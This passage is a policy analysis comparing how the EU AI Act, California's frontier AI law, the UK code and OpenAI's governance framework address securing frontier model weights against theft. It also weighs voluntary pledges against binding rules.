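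The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models or order recalls were due to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act allows fines for providers of these models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

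### California enforces a company's own words

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer uses cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

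California's act sets no minimum level of security and names no class of attacker, and neither does the Seoul promise to explain how a company would protect its weights. But under the act, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which can include a company's failure to follow its own framework or a materially false statement about compliance. If the act had applied to the 2025 dispute over ASL-3, the attorney general could have demanded the evidence that Anthropic's critics lacked.

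A million dollars is a small sum for companies of this size, so the act probably influences them more through embarrassment and legal discovery than through the fine. The act also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise description of defences creates more ways to break the law than a vague one. It lets a company weaken its framework as long as the company publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

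California's rules on reporting weight thefts are much weaker than the EU's. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as a critical safety incident in California only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovered a theft could therefore have to report it to the EU within days, but not to California unless someone was killed or injured as a result.

| Text | What it requires for weights | Whom it covers | Whether it binds |
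|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC guidelines, November 2023 | Guard against theft of the weights and copying through queries | Mainly providers of AI systems | No |
| UK code, January 2025 | Proportionate protection if the weights could be confidential | Any developer, except for pure academic research | No |
| European standard, December 2025 | The same as the UK code | Any developer that chooses to apply it | Not by itself |
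| EU AI Act and code, 2025 | Adequate security, with named attackers and controls in the code | Providers of the most capable models in the EU | The Act binds, and the code is one way to comply |
| California's act, 2025 | A published description of security, which the company must follow | Large developers of frontier models | Yes |

### What the law changed in OpenAI's text

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is both its California framework and the public summary of its EU one. The EU code's influence is clear in the framework's four headings for security measures: protection of unreleased model weights, hardening interface access to unreleased parameters, insider threats, and security assurance. The EU appendix has the same headings in the same order, except that the first refers to "parameters" instead of weights.

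The law also seems to have filled some gaps. In 2023 OpenAI presented its outside audits as a protection for personal information. It now cites the same kind of audit in support of a security programme that covers model weights. It also names the legal entities responsible for compliance, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and the Irish entity's board oversees these risks for the EU. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once a year, and to draw up a corrective plan if it finds that it has not followed the EU code.

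OpenAI's definition of serious risk includes harm from the "storage" of a model as well as from its use, which could cover theft from a server before any release. Elsewhere, though, OpenAI limits its risk assessment process to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally. It is unclear whether a powerful model that OpenAI had trained but not yet used would get the full assessment.

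OpenAI's public text is less exact than the code it follows. The code specifies encryption of at least 256-bit strength, a register of every copy and access reviews every six months. OpenAI mentions encryption but not its strength, and "regular review" but not how often, and it leaves out the register. It also doesn't publish which attackers its Security Goal covers. OpenAI may have given the AI Office these details in confidence, as the code allows. The legal duty has given the public a better organised list of controls, but no clear statement of what those controls should withstand.

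OpenAI keeps its older Preparedness Framework alongside this document and says the framework can go further than the law requires. Readers now have to consult both documents to learn how OpenAI protects its weights, and the two may define the worst risks differently.

### Descent and resemblance

The AI Act did not grow out of the Seoul pledge. EU governments gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies announced their commitments, and negotiators had settled its substance months earlier. The G7 is a much more likely source, because the suggestion in the Act's preamble to secure "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" uses the same list as the G7's Hiroshima code.

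The EU code is a harder case because it came after Seoul. Its framework, risk tiers and rule against proceeding when risks are unacceptable resemble what companies had promised there. But its security commitment and the accompanying appendix cite the AI Act and don't mention Seoul. Yoshua Bengio, who said in 2024 that regulation would have to accompany the Seoul promises, chaired one of the code's working groups. Markus Anderljung, who had helped to analyse how the UK catalogue's processes could become law, was a vice-chair. This overlap in people makes influence likely but doesn't show that any particular sentence came from Britain or Seoul.

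Companies' own practice is another possible link. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures in the code's third draft with excerpts from what leading companies had already published. Such a comparison can show that a legal measure was familiar to the industry, but not who thought of it first. California's legislature was more open about drawing on company practice, and noted in the act's findings that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. The Seoul commitments had helped to spread that practice. The act's phrase "unreleased model weights" also appears in the Seoul text, but in both cases it could have come from the White House commitments of July 2023.

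Later summits did little to advance the pledge. The leaders' statement from Paris in February 2025 noted the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits but added nothing on weights, and neither Britain nor the United States signed it. In New Delhi a year later, companies made new commitments to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

### Should the duty be voluntary?

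The British government kept its code voluntary partly because respondents seemed to support that approach. Of those who answered the question, 80 per cent supported its plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard. This is weaker support for a voluntary code than it looks, because the government asked about both parts together and did not ask whether the rules should be compulsory. Some of the 11 per cent who said no thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted mandatory requirements immediately. A few other respondents supported making them mandatory later.

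The government also wanted to avoid being prescriptive. That is sensible for a code covering every AI developer in the country, since many are small firms that foreign intelligence services would have little reason to target. The reasoning is less persuasive for frontier developers, because the EU code names the attackers to guard against and still lets companies substitute their own controls.

Voluntary pledges have the advantage of speed and reach. Sixteen companies from several continents accepted the Seoul commitments on a single day. More than two years separated political agreement on the EU's AI Act from the planned start of enforcement, and the Act applies only to companies that offer models in the EU. A developer in Abu Dhabi or Beijing that stays out of that market can sign a pledge but has no duty to the EU's AI Office. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought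 the code might still shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide by serving as a minimum standard.

The best argument for binding rules is that they would weaken the companies' own reasons for holding back. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both make some of their security depend on what competitors do. That makes sense for a single company, but there is much less reason for it once every serious competitor has to meet the same requirement, and a law is the ordinary way to achieve that.

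Binding rules can still require too little security. The EU code's minimum corresponds to SL3, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research. A company could meet the minimum and remain vulnerable to theft by a capable state, unless it decided for itself to expect attacks from such a state.
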